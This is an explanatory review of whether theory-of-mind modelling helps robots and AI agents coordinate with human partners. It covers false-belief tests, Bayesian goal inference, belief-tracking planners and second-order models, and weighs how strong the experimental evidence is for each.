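# Does theory-of-mind modelling help AI agents and robots coordinate with people?

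## What it means for a machine to model its partner's mind

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, goals and intentions to an agent and to use them to predict what it will do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff began studying it systematically in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it, and developmental psychologists soon asked the same about children. Since about 2000, roboticists and AI researchers have tried to build something like it into machines. They mostly hope that a robot or software agent with a working model of its human partner will be easier to work with, but they have done more to build such models than to test whether they help.

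For machines, a broad definition works best. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) uses one from the psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, under which a system has theory of mind (ToM) if it predicts or explains another agent's behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states that belong to that agent's own perspective. The system doesn't need a human-like mind. A program qualifies if it stores "she thinks the cup is in the cupboard" separately from "the cup is on the table", and predicts from the stored belief that she will open the cupboard.

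### False beliefs and the orders of theory of mind

A separate record of someone's belief only matters when the belief differs from the facts. Psychologists therefore test for ToM with false beliefs, such as a person's belief about where an object is after somebody has moved it unseen. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983. In its best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child who has watched this must say where Sally will look when she comes back. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two control questions that go with the test: where the toy is now, and where it was at the start. These identify children who have lost track of the story.

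The right answer is the basket. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, point out that most three-year-olds get this kind of question wrong and consistently name the object's real location. Children start to pass at around four, though Mao and colleagues say the ability becomes fully stable at five or six.

First-order ToM is a model of what somebody else believes or wants. Higher-order ToM is a model of what one agent believes about another's beliefs, and second-order ToM is its simplest form. The usual test for second-order ToM is a story about two friends, usually called John and Mary, who see an ice-cream van in the park. Later each of them hears separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The test question, which *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*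 put to schoolchildren, is where one friend thinks the other will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is that John thinks Mary will go to the park. A child who answers "the church" may have correctly worked out where Mary believes the van is, but missed that John doesn't know she has heard about the move.

Earlier research summarised in *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) found that success on second-order tasks begins at about five or six, reaches roughly 65% at seven and is complete by eleven. The age depends a good deal on how the task is presented. Children typically pass the original van story at seven, but they pass a simplified version at five, when the number of characters and scenes is changed and the questions give some extra help. Second-order stories also demand more memory and language than first-order ones, so some of the delay may have little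 to do with the difficulty of nesting beliefs.

Arslan and colleagues modified the ordinary second-order story to find out how children reason when they fail it. In the ordinary story, the object's real location and the first-order answer are the same place, so a wrong answer doesn't show which kind of reasoning the child used. In the modified story, Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her do it through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. Then, with both children out of the room, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The children being tested are asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. A child who goes by reality alone says the TV stand (a zero-order answer). A child who goes by Murat's belief says the toy box (a first-order answer), and a child who goes by Ayla's belief about Murat's belief says the drawer, which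 is correct. Among 72 children aged five and six, only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, so most of the children who failed were reasoning about Murat's belief but not about Ayla's belief about it.

An agent's reasoning depth is the number of times it nests its model of its partner. Papers on machines also call this "ToM order" or "level k", and their counts can start at different points, so one paper's level 1 may be another's level 0.

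### What a partner model could add to joint action

In joint action, two or more agents coordinate what they do, in time and space, to bring about a shared result. A simple case is two people, Ana and Ben, carrying a table through a house. Suppose Ana has a decent model of what Ben wants and believes.

Her model of Ben's mind lets her predict what he will do. When he glances at the left-hand door, she starts swinging her end of the table round before he turns. She can also divide the work sensibly, taking the lower end on the stairs because she knows he wants to spare his shoulder. She can correct a misunderstanding, too. Ben was out of the room when the family decided that the table should go to the study, so he still thinks it is going to the kitchen. The Sally-Anne task tests whether someone can recognise this kind of false belief. The model also helps her decide when to speak. It is worth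 warning Ben about a step if he is walking backwards towards it and has never seen it, but she doesn't need to if he has just carried four chairs over it.

Second-order reasoning also applies here. Ben slows down near the step because he believes Ana hasn't noticed it. If she understands why he has slowed, she says "I've seen it" and they carry on. If she doesn't, she may think he is tired and put the table down.

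Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, give a similar list for robots: handling false beliefs, acting proactively, actively looking for missing information, and learning about people as something different from objects. They checked seven robot and software architectures against this list. Six had some way of tracking beliefs, but only two showed any proactive behaviour, and none actively looked for missing information. One of the seven, by Devin and colleagues, does address when to speak. Its robot estimated its partner's goals and plans while the two cleared a table, and gave the partner only the necessary information.

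But when Ana and Ben carry a table, much of their coordination comes from the forces they feel through it. Ana feels a pull to the left and gives way without forming any view of what Ben has in mind. Jung observes that most robotics research on joint action assumes that successful collaboration depends on inferring or modelling the partner's internal states. A more demanding test, suggested by this example, is whether such a model adds anything to what the partners already get from reacting to each other.

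### Three meanings of "a robot with theory of mind"

The phrase "modelling a partner's mind" covers a system that computes its partner's mental states, a robot scripted to talk as if it does, and a person's belief that the robot does. Each of these can occur without the others.

A system that models its partner's mind represents the partner's goals or beliefs, updates that representation from what the partner does, and chooses its own actions partly on that basis. One common method, Bayesian inverse planning, infers which goals and beliefs would have made the observed behaviour likely. With a scripted robot, a designer writes a line such as "you probably think the cup is still in the cupboard" and programs the robot to speak it at the right moment. Both robots may say the same words, and the difference shows only when the partner does something the designer did not foresee.

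People can believe that a machine understands them even when it has no model of their minds. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 conversation program ELIZA followed a script, yet some users hinted that it understood their psychological needs (Gurney, Hughes and colleagues, 2025, *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*). In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) distinguish studies of whether people attribute theory of mind to robots from studies that build similar reasoning into robots. In the first group, they include a 2020 experiment by Jaime Banks, in which people interpreted robots' behaviour much as they interpret human behaviour, provided that the robots gave clear social cues.

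If participants call a robot "understanding" in a questionnaire, that does not prove the robot computed anything about them. A system may also track its partner's beliefs accurately and help the work go more smoothly without the partner noticing. People form models of the machine whether or not it models them. When each models the other, researchers call it mutual theory of mind.

### What would count as evidence

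To test whether modelling a partner's mind improves coordination with people, an experiment needs an ablation, real human partners, a task that requires coordination, and an objective outcome.

An ablation compares a system with and without one component, here the theory-of-mind (ToM) module. Without an ablation, it is hard to tell whether a new belief-tracking robot outperforms an older one because of its ToM module or because it has a better planner or camera. The task also matters, because a partner model can't help if each side can do its share while ignoring the other. The outcome should be a measured result of the teamwork, such as score, completion time or errors, because a script alone can raise questionnaire ratings.

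Few studies meet the whole standard. Bauer and colleagues examined eight recent ToM studies in human-robot interaction and found that none reported how many interactions succeeded or failed. Only two had at least 100 participants. These counts are a coarse measure of quality, since a study can measure completion time without counting failures, a well-designed experiment with forty people can detect a large effect, and two of the eight studies were about attribution. Even so, the counts are low for a literature whose main claims are about better collaboration.

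Many researchers test with a program that simulates the human partner instead. Programs cost little and can run for as long as needed, which helps because learning systems can need a lot of data. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict agents' behaviour from their movements around a grid, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation that an infant learning that way would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations every day for six months.

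Tests with simulated partners can miss how real people behave. Many ToM models assume that people choose whatever brings the greatest net benefit, but Mao and colleagues object that real people have limited information, cognitive capacity and time. If the simulated partner rests on the same assumption as the model being tested, the two will match, and a good score will be little evidence that the model works with people. Using a second robot in place of the human has the same problem. Vanderelst and Winfield showed their "ethical" robot, one of the architectures Bianco and Ognibene review, keeping a human proxy from harm, but the proxy was another robot of the same type.

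Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a language model as a proxy for a person watching a robot and had it judge what that person would make of the robot's movements. In one variation, the person had only a blurred view and could not have judged at all. Bauer and colleagues conclude from the study that language models are not reliable ToM agents. The models tested are now old, but newer ones would still need to be checked against real people.

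Question-answering benchmarks, which give a language model stories like Sally-Anne as text, have a different problem because they prompt the model to reason about mental states. Gurney and colleagues distinguish this prompted ToM from spontaneous ToM, where the reasoning arises without a request. As Ana carries the table down the hall, nobody asks her where Ben thinks it is going, so she has to notice in time that it matters. Benchmark results can also be fragile. By 2024 language models had reached human level on at least some of the classic tests, but Tomer Ullman had found in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories could undo their performance. Newer models may well handle those particular changes. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on ToM and AI, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report that the psychologist Geoff Bird used a keynote there to call for abandoning inadequate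 tests, and that scientists and engineers remain far apart on what exactly constitutes ToM.

### How the idea entered robotics

Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (2002) discussed how engineers might use two psychological accounts of how children develop ToM, by Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen, to build robots that interact naturally with people. According to Jung, it is generally regarded as the first systematic attempt to bring such models into robotics. Over the following decade others applied the idea to dialogue, teamwork, gaze and emotion. In January 2018 Science Robotics published a list of ten grand challenges for the field, which an expert panel had picked from survey responses (Crowe, 2018, *10 Biggest Challenges in Robotics*). According to Design World's *10 biggest challenges in robotics*, the list named "building a robotic theory of mind" as one of three hard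 problems within the challenge of social robots, alongside modelling social dynamics and learning social and moral norms, though Jung counts ToM as one of the ten challenges.

Researchers hold three positions on how much of this a machine needs to work well with people. Many think it should track its partner's goals and beliefs, because these drive what the partner does next. Some say it should also model what the partner thinks about others' thoughts, including the machine's, because people in teams constantly act on such guesses. Jung and other critics reply that coordination comes mainly from continuous mutual adjustment, and that inferring hidden mental states is sometimes useful but a poor foundation for coordination.

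## The case for tracking a partner's goals and beliefs

A robot that models its partner's goals and beliefs can predict what she will do in a situation where it has never seen her act, while one that has only learned her habits has little basis for predicting it.

Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, point out that people in teams estimate what their teammates know and use the estimate to plan and communicate, while robots typically treat people as black boxes. Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, argues that a robot needs less data if it treats people as agents with intentions rather than as black boxes. A person's policy, the rule that determines how she acts in each situation, could in principle be almost anything, so a robot that assumes nothing about it has a great deal to learn. A robot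 that assumes people have intentions only has to consider policies that serve some goal. The assumption is sometimes false, but it lets the robot make useful predictions from a few observations.

### Inferring a goal from an action

Suppose a robot is helping Ana in a kitchen. She wants either tea or soup, and the robot has no reason to expect one more than the other. She reaches towards a shelf that holds the teapot and also some bowls. The robot can work backwards from the reach to the goal with Bayes' rule:

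$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of goal $g$ before the robot saw anything. $P(a \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability that Ana would take action $a$ if $g$ were her goal. $P(g \mid a)$ is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the action. This method is called Bayesian inverse planning because it reasons from actions to goals, the reverse of ordinary planning.

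To calculate the likelihoods, the robot needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that Ana always takes the best action, one clumsy reach could permanently rule out her real goal. The usual model therefore treats her as "noisily rational", or Boltzmann-rational, meaning she is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

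$Q_g(a)$ measures how good action $a$ is for achieving $g$, taking into account what she can do afterwards. $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

Say Ana can either reach for the shelf or open the fridge, and $\beta$ is 1. If she wants tea, reaching is better than opening the fridge by 1.39 units, and the formula gives a reach a probability of 0.8. If she wants soup, reaching is worse by 0.85 units, and the probability is 0.3. After one reach, the probability that she wants tea is

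$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

If she reaches for the shelf again, the robot uses this posterior as its new prior, and the probability of tea rises to 0.88.

The robot still has to decide whether to act on its estimate. Suppose it could fetch the tea from the next room. That would save Ana 10 seconds if she wants tea, but delay her by 30 if she wants soup, because the robot would be away when she needs its help. Fetching the tea therefore saves her time on average only if the probability that she wants tea is above 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75. After one reach, the probability is 0.73 and fetching the tea would delay her by about a second on average ($0.73 \times 10 - 0.27 \times 30$), so the robot should wait. After two reaches, it would save her about 5 seconds, so the robot should go.

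Waiting can be better than helping right away, even when helping right away is better than doing nothing. If correctly fetching the tea saved Ana 15 seconds, a robot that went after her first reach would save her 2.7 seconds on average. If it watched one more action and went only if she reached again, it would save her 6.3 seconds on average, before counting the delay. So the robot should keep watching unless doing so delays her by more than about three and a half seconds.

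*Decision Making in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a system that infers people's intentions from their movements and surroundings. It combines Bayesian networks with Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Once it has inferred a goal, the system can either give the person information that corrects a mistaken belief or physically help. In a user study, the model inferred intentions nearly as well as people do. This is evidence that the inference works, but it doesn't show whether the help improves teamwork. *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* proposes a similar link between inference and action, in which the robot estimates what the person may be doing and passes the estimate to a planner that models the person's preferred plan.

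### If the model is wrong or the goal changes

One objection is that people don't choose the way the Boltzmann formula describes. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot sets $\beta$ at 2 when the right value for Ana is 1. It then overestimates how reliably she picks the better action, and puts the probability of tea at 0.86 after a single reach. It leaves at once, although it should have waited according to the correct model.

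Setting $\beta$ too low does less damage here. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the robot needs to see three reaches instead of two before it goes, so Ana gets her tea a little later. A designer who is unsure how consistent people are can therefore choose a lower value, at least when wrong help is worse than late help.

A low $\beta$ doesn't correct for errors that follow a pattern. If Ana reaches for that shelf out of habit whatever she is making, her second reach gives the robot almost no new information, but the calculation above counts it as fresh evidence. Defenders can rightly reply that the model should include the habit, but someone has to discover it first.

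Goals that change midway are easier to deal with. Suppose Ana reaches for the shelf ten times and then decides to make soup instead of tea. A robot that assumes her goal is fixed is by then almost certain she wants tea, and she would have to go to the fridge eight times before it rated soup as more likely. If the robot instead allows a 10% chance that she switches goals between one action and the next, two trips to the fridge are enough, but it is a little slower to commit. After two reaches for the shelf, it gives tea a probability of 0.85 rather than 0.88, and that probability never goes much above 0.94 however often she reaches.

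This works only for goals on the robot's list. If Ana gives up on cooking and looks for a takeaway menu, the robot will still divide its belief between tea and soup. It needs a way to represent "neither" and a default action, such as waiting, for when nothing on the list explains what she is doing.

### Keeping a record of what the partner has seen

A robot can be right about Ana's goal and still predict her actions badly if she is mistaken about the state of the kitchen. Devin and Alami (2016) address this problem in *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, where a robot and a person are already carrying out a shared plan. The robot keeps its own record of the facts and a separate estimate of what its partner knows. This estimate covers physical facts and the task's goals, plans and actions, and the robot updates it partly by working out what the partner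 can perceive from her position.

The robot then compares the two records. If they differ, it speaks only if the difference could endanger the plan. Suppose the robot moves the sponge while Ben is on the phone. It should tell him where the sponge is if his next job is to wipe the table, but it doesn't need to tell him if he has already wiped it.

In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) present this earlier work as showing that a robot can adapt to its partner's decisions and communicate when needed, but they cite no measured gain in teamwork from it. They also point out that a robot that tracks beliefs only while carrying out a plan can react to a false belief but can't plan its work to prevent one. Some of a partner's absences are predictable, and a robot could plan for those.

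In their example, a robot and a human cook pasta together. The robot has to turn on the stove and clean the counter, the human has to fetch the pasta from the next room and pour it into the pot, and either can salt the water. The robot can't control whether the human salts the water or fetches the pasta first, so the planner builds a tree with a branch for each choice she might make.

For every fact, the planner stores the true value and the value the human probably believes. It also stores where the fact holds and whether a person can see it. Anyone in the kitchen can see that the stove is on, but salt in the water is invisible, so a person knows about it only if she added it or was there when the robot did.

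After each action, the planner updates the human's beliefs in two steps. First, she learns all the effects of the action if she performed it or was in the same place as the robot when the robot performed it. Then she learns every visible fact about the place where she is now.

Suppose the human goes to fetch the pasta, and the robot turns on the stove and salts the water while she is out. When she returns, she sees that the stove is on but still believes the water has no salt in it. The planner works out what she would do next given her beliefs, and what she would do if she knew the truth. In the first case she might add salt again, and in the second she would pour in the pasta. Because these actions differ, Favier and colleagues call her false belief "relevant", and the robot has to deal with it. If the robot also cleaned the counter while she was out, her false belief about the counter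 wouldn't affect what she does next, so the robot needn't mention it.

The planner tries correcting single facts, then pairs, and so on, until her remaining false beliefs no longer affect her next action. This gives the smallest set of facts she needs, and the robot tells her only those. If it wouldn't make her wait, the robot can instead delay adding the salt until she is back and can see it happen, so that it doesn't have to say anything.

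Favier and colleagues tested the planner on 1,536 generated problems, split equally between cooking, packing boxes and car maintenance. The human and the robot started with different beliefs in 87.5% of them. The group's previous planner, which had no general way to handle such differences, solved 18.7% of the problems, and the new one solved all of them. The robot told the human something in about 73% of the new planner's plans, or 68% when it could also delay actions. More than 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief at some point, so the robot often left a false belief uncorrected because it didn't matter.

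The previous planner also did badly in an earlier test, solving 21.8% of the problems, while a first version of the belief-tracking planner solved them all (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022, *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*). About a fifth of the failures were deadlocks, such as the human waiting for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot.

No people took part in either test, and the simulated human followed the planner's own model, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the planner would do with real cooks. The comparison does show that when a partner has false beliefs, a planner that ignores them will often produce plans that can't work. It doesn't show how often real partners hold such beliefs, or whether they would rather be told about the salt or taste the water.

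The model also has three limitations. It assumes that the robot always knows the truth, including what the human did out of the robot's sight. It can't represent a human who is unsure, so it treats a cook who comes back and wonders whether there is any salt as believing that there is none. It also allows only one of the two to act at a time, although *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation*, a 2026 abstract, combines this kind of belief tracking with a model of people and robots acting at the same time.

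### Explaining an unexpected action

In the pasta example, the human is wrong about the salt because she wasn't there when it went in. People also forget things they have seen or heard, and sometimes they know all the relevant facts and still do something unexpected. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011), in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, built a robot that tries to work out why its teammate did something it didn't expect. It simulates several versions of her, which differ in what she believes or in which path she takes given the same beliefs, and picks the one most likely to have produced her behaviour.

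The simulations run on a cognitive architecture, a program that imitates how people perceive, remember and act. Trafton and colleagues describe the architecture in *ACT-R/E* and give an example. A robot and a human have orders to patrol the south area after their current one, but new orders then send them west instead. When they finish, the human heads south. The robot simulates her with different possible beliefs and finds that she would go south if she had remembered the old orders, so it reminds her that the orders have changed.

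In the Boltzmann model, heading south would be a random slip, and the robot would learn nothing about what to say. The simulation identifies a specific mistake that a reminder can correct. This partly addresses the worry about patterned errors, since the architecture has memories that fade and choices that vary, but it helps only with the kinds of error built into it.

Trafton and colleagues argue for this approach by comparing it with two simpler ones. A robot could assume that whatever its teammate does is right, but they say this leads the team to make more errors. It could question everything unexpected, but people tend to ignore constant reminders. In the 2011 experiment, Hiatt and colleagues compared all three approaches. Thirty-five people watched videos of the robot working with an actor in a patrol scenario and an office scenario, each with two moments when the actor did something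 unexpected. One version of the robot worked out why the actor had done it, another pointed out every discrepancy, and the third followed along.

On a seven-point scale, viewers gave the theory-of-mind robot an average of 6.2 for intelligence. The robot that pointed out discrepancies got 5.0 and the one that followed along got 2.8. Naturalness scores were in the same order, at 5.7, 4.6 and 3.3. These are clear differences, and the robot that pointed out discrepancies is a sensible comparison because it also spoke up when something went wrong. But nobody in the study worked with the robot, and a scripted robot could have produced the same videos.

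A second study by the group put people in a room with the robot. The group first checked a model of how memory for a task fades during an interruption against 39 people retelling a memorised, soap-opera-like story. The model's prediction of how often the storytellers needed help after an interruption was within three percentage points of the actual rate. Then 22 new participants told the story to a robot. For 11 of them, the robot used the model to predict whether they had lost their place and, if so, repeated the last thing they had said. It gave the other 11 no help.

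According to Trafton and colleagues, the robot helped everyone who seemed to need it and had few false alarms. When they later ran the model on the people who had received no help, it identified more than 70% of those who had needed help and nobody who hadn't. Participants who got help rated the robot as more natural and more useful. This is better evidence than the videos because the model made its predictions about real people as they spoke. However, the study was very small and compared the robot with one that never helped. A robot that repeated the last sentence after every interruption might have done nearly as well.

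Trafton and colleagues also cite work from 2011 in which Ratwani and Trafton used eye tracking to predict when people were about to skip a final step after finishing the main part of a task. People made fewer errors as a result. The system monitored people doing their own task rather than sharing one with them, so this is only indirect evidence about coordination. It does suggest that a model of someone's attention and memory can be accurate enough to be useful.

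### Deciding when to step in

A robot that correctly detects a person's false beliefs can still be a nuisance if it corrects every one. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) mainly tested the timing of help. In one scenario, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

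The MindClaw system has a table that lists where each object is and, separately, where each person believes it is. After each new observation, a dispatcher chooses whether to update the table, reason about somebody's beliefs and goals, generate an action or do nothing. It can generate an action only after the reasoning step has found that a false belief or unstated goal is hindering the person. Some of the dispatcher's decisions follow fixed rules, which a language model extracted from earlier successes and failures, and a language model makes the rest.

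Zhang and colleagues tested MindClaw in two household simulators with simulated people. It stepped in at the right time in 35.7% of episodes where someone needed help (the abstract gives 36.6%, which doesn't fit the reported average) and stayed out of the way in 99.9% of episodes where nobody did. It completed the task in 14.4% of episodes. GPT-5.4, used directly, stepped in at the right time in 10.6% and completed the task in 3.8%. Stronger models have since come out, so the gap may be smaller now.

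The score for staying silent can be misleading because a model can get 100% by never stepping in. OneThinker, one of the models tested, did this and scored 0% for helping, for an average of 50%. MindClaw's average was higher, at 67.8%, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the moments when someone needed help.

Zhang and colleagues also tested MindClaw without the belief table. Its average fell from 67.8% to 61.4%, and it completed no tasks. In most cases where it should have acted, the dispatcher never generated an action. This is direct evidence that MindClaw depends on its record of people's beliefs, but weaker evidence that any good assistant would need one, because Zhang and colleagues designed the rest of the system around the table. The table wasn't enough on its own, since MindClaw completed only 3.1% of tasks when it had the table but not the extracted rules.

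MindClaw responds to a false belief only after it causes trouble, while Favier and colleagues' planner deals with it before the person can act on it. Which is better depends on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a warning takes two seconds of the listener's time. If there is a 30% chance that she will salt the water twice, and a ruined pot would waste ten minutes, she loses three minutes on average when the robot stays silent, so it should speak before she reaches for the salt. If there is a 5% chance that David will want the apple this afternoon, and he would spend 20 seconds looking for it, he loses only one second on average, so the robot should say nothing.

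Once David sets off towards the wrong cupboard, however, the search is nearly certain, and the robot could save him most of the 20 seconds by speaking up. MindClaw therefore waits too long, since it helps only after he has failed to find the apple. The planner, by contrast, intervenes too readily, because it treats every false belief that would change the person's next action as worth correcting, even if the change is harmless. Favier and colleagues themselves call its reasoning "myopic" for this reason. A better rule would combine the two approaches by weighing, at each moment, the harm the mistake would probably do against the harm of interrupting, much as the robot in the tea example did when deciding whether to go.

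### What the modelling costs

The full calculation soon requires too much computation to be practical. Inverse planning has to solve a planning problem for every goal on the list. If Ana may also be mistaken, the robot has to consider each goal together with each set of beliefs she might hold. If she could be right or wrong about each of twenty facts, there are more than a million such sets.

Practical systems take shortcuts. Favier and colleagues store a single best guess about what the human believes for each fact, so twenty facts need only twenty extra entries, but their model cannot represent a human who is unsure. They plan before the work starts so that nobody has to wait, but the tree of possible plans grows quickly. If the human has two options at each of ten points, the tree has 1,024 branches. Hiatt and colleagues' robot runs its simulations only after a teammate has done something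 unexpected.

MindClaw saves computation by reasoning about beliefs only when the dispatcher triggers it. It used about 4,500 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) per episode, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-5.4 used directly. So adding a model of the partner doesn't have to make a system use more computation, at least when the alternative is to run a large model on every observation. Trafton and colleagues concede that a simulated human mind is the wrong tool for tasks that need a fast and numerically exact answer.

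All of these systems model the partner's beliefs about the task. Favier and colleagues note that a richer formalism, dynamic epistemic logic, can also represent uncertainty and nested beliefs, such as what Ana thinks the robot knows about the salt. To use it, a designer has to specify in each action's description what everyone present would notice, including what a person sees when she walks into a room.

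## The case for modelling what the partner thinks about others' thoughts

A person who works with a robot forms beliefs about the robot as well as about the task. Suppose a robot warns Ben about obstacles in the hallway only when he seems to have missed one. After a week, Ben relies on these warnings and stops looking down. One day an open door blocks the robot's view of a step, so it gives no warning, and Ben takes its silence to mean that the way is clear.

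A robot with only a first-order model would miss this problem. It can compare Ben's beliefs about the step with its own knowledge, but here it knows nothing about the step, so it has nothing to compare. To see the danger, it has to represent that Ben thinks the robot can see the step. The distinct benefit researchers claim for second-order ToM is that the robot can foresee how its partner will interpret what it does or fails to say, and can act accordingly.

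### How a partner reads the robot's behaviour

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, make this argument about movement. A plan is "legible" if someone watching can easily tell what it is for. They argue that a robot needs second-order ToM to produce a legible plan, because the plan must lead the observer to form a correct belief about the robot's goal.

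Their method turns inverse planning around. The robot assumes that the observer is inferring its goal from its actions, and picks actions that make the inference easy. For each goal $g$, the observer asks how much of a detour the actions so far, $\pi$, would be:

$$R(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{cost of the best plan for } g}{\text{cost of the best plan for } g \text{ that includes } \pi} \qquad P(\pi \mid g) \propto e^{R(\pi, g)/\tau}$$

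$R$ is 1 if the actions involve no detour, and $\tau$ sets how much the observer allows for detours. Suppose the robot is going to fetch either a cup from the left or a plate from the right, and each trip takes ten steps. If it sets off straight ahead, which suits both trips, the observer can only guess. If it turns left at once, the trip to the cup takes 11 steps, while a trip to the plate would now take 14. With $\tau$ at 0.1, this one-step detour raises the observer's probability that the robot is fetching the cup from 0.5 to 0.88.

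Persiani and Hellström found this kind of trade-off on standard planning problems, though some problems left more room for legible plans than others. They ran no experiments with people, but they cite experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which people worked more fluently with a robot when its arm movements were legible.

The observer may also misunderstand what the robot is doing, for example because she can't see some of its actions. Persiani and Hellström therefore have the robot work out which plan she would think it was following, and judge the legibility of that plan. Otherwise the robot might take a detour to make its intentions clearer, but in a place she can't see.

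A robot's remarks can mislead people in the same way. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) describes a card game in which a person teaches a robot a sorting rule by placing one card at a time, and the robot comments after each card. If the robot says that reds belong in pile 1, the teacher may think it is certain, when it still can't tell whether the pile is for reds or for diamonds. If it mentions pile 3 while she is working on pile 1, she may think it is confused and reteach what it has already learned. Callaghan and colleagues want the robot to model what the teacher thinks it knows, and to start its remarks with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

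Teaching is a good case for second-order modelling because first-order modelling adds nothing. As Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) point out in *What Do You Think I Think?*, the teacher knows the rule, so a model of her beliefs about it is just a copy of the rule. She can only be wrong about what the learner knows. But a robot doesn't need a second-order model to choose between saying "I know" and "I think". It can use its own confidence, as the simplest learner in the study did. The second-order model was used to detect when the teacher was wrong about what the robot knew, so that the robot could add a remark about it. With that model, people taught with more informative cards, but their sessions were no shorter.

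### A proposal to extend Machine Theory of Mind

Tavella and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*, review three computational models of ToM, all of which predict how a single agent will move around a grid. They conclude that most researchers have kept to first-order ToM, which they think may not be enough given how complex social interaction is.

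They give several examples. Warehouse robots could work out each other's current mental states and plan around them. A care robot could give better advice by considering the perspectives of an elderly person and of other people. A robot that already estimates how far it can trust a person could also estimate how far another robot trusts that person.

The paper is a proposal and has no results. It starts from ToMnet, the network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. ToMnet has three parts:

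- The character network reads an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes what the agent is generally like, such as which object it prefers.
- The mental-state network does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode, taking its character into account.
- The prediction network combines both lists with the current state of the grid. It predicts the agent's next move, which object it will take and which squares it will probably visit.

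Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet's three networks together on many agents, so that it could model a new agent from a few episodes. They also tested it on a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction saw the object it wanted, but had to visit another spot before returning for it. Sometimes the objects swapped places before it returned. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if it could see the swap, but its behaviour didn't change if it couldn't. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it received the whole grid as input, but it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

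Tavella and colleagues chose ToMnet partly because it separates past experience from the current situation, much as people use both long-term and working memory to think about other minds. Their new test has two agents, one black and one green. Each must reach an intermediate spot and then a final goal, and the black agent's task is to get between the green agent and its target. The green agent's intermediate spot may be inside or outside the black agent's view. The target then moves with a fixed probability. The model has to predict where the black agent thinks the green agent thinks the target is.

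Suppose the target moves from left to right. Both agents see this, but the black agent can't see the green agent and assumes it missed the move. The black agent therefore goes left to block the green agent, which actually heads right. A model that tracked only the black agent's beliefs about the target would wrongly predict that the black agent goes right, so the test requires nested beliefs. However, blocking someone is closer to competition than to teamwork. A robot can usually just ask its partner what they know, which an opponent would have reason to hide.

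There are two proposed ways to extend ToMnet to two agents. One is to widen it so that the same networks take in both agents' movements and make predictions about both. The other is to use one model per agent and feed the first model's output into the second, which combines it with information about the second agent. This second approach keeps the models of the two agents separate but doubles the size of the system.

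Separate models fit the idea of a nested belief better, but only in one direction. If the green agent's model feeds into the black agent's, the system has a natural place to represent what the black agent thinks the green one believes, but not the reverse. The widened network takes less compute, but it might learn to predict the black agent's moves from who could see whom, without representing any beliefs.

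Rabinowitz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem for first-order beliefs by training agents to report where they thought each object was, then training ToMnet to predict those reports. Doing the same for second-order beliefs would mean training a black agent to report where it thinks the green agent believes the target is. Tavella and colleagues don't explain how they would do this.

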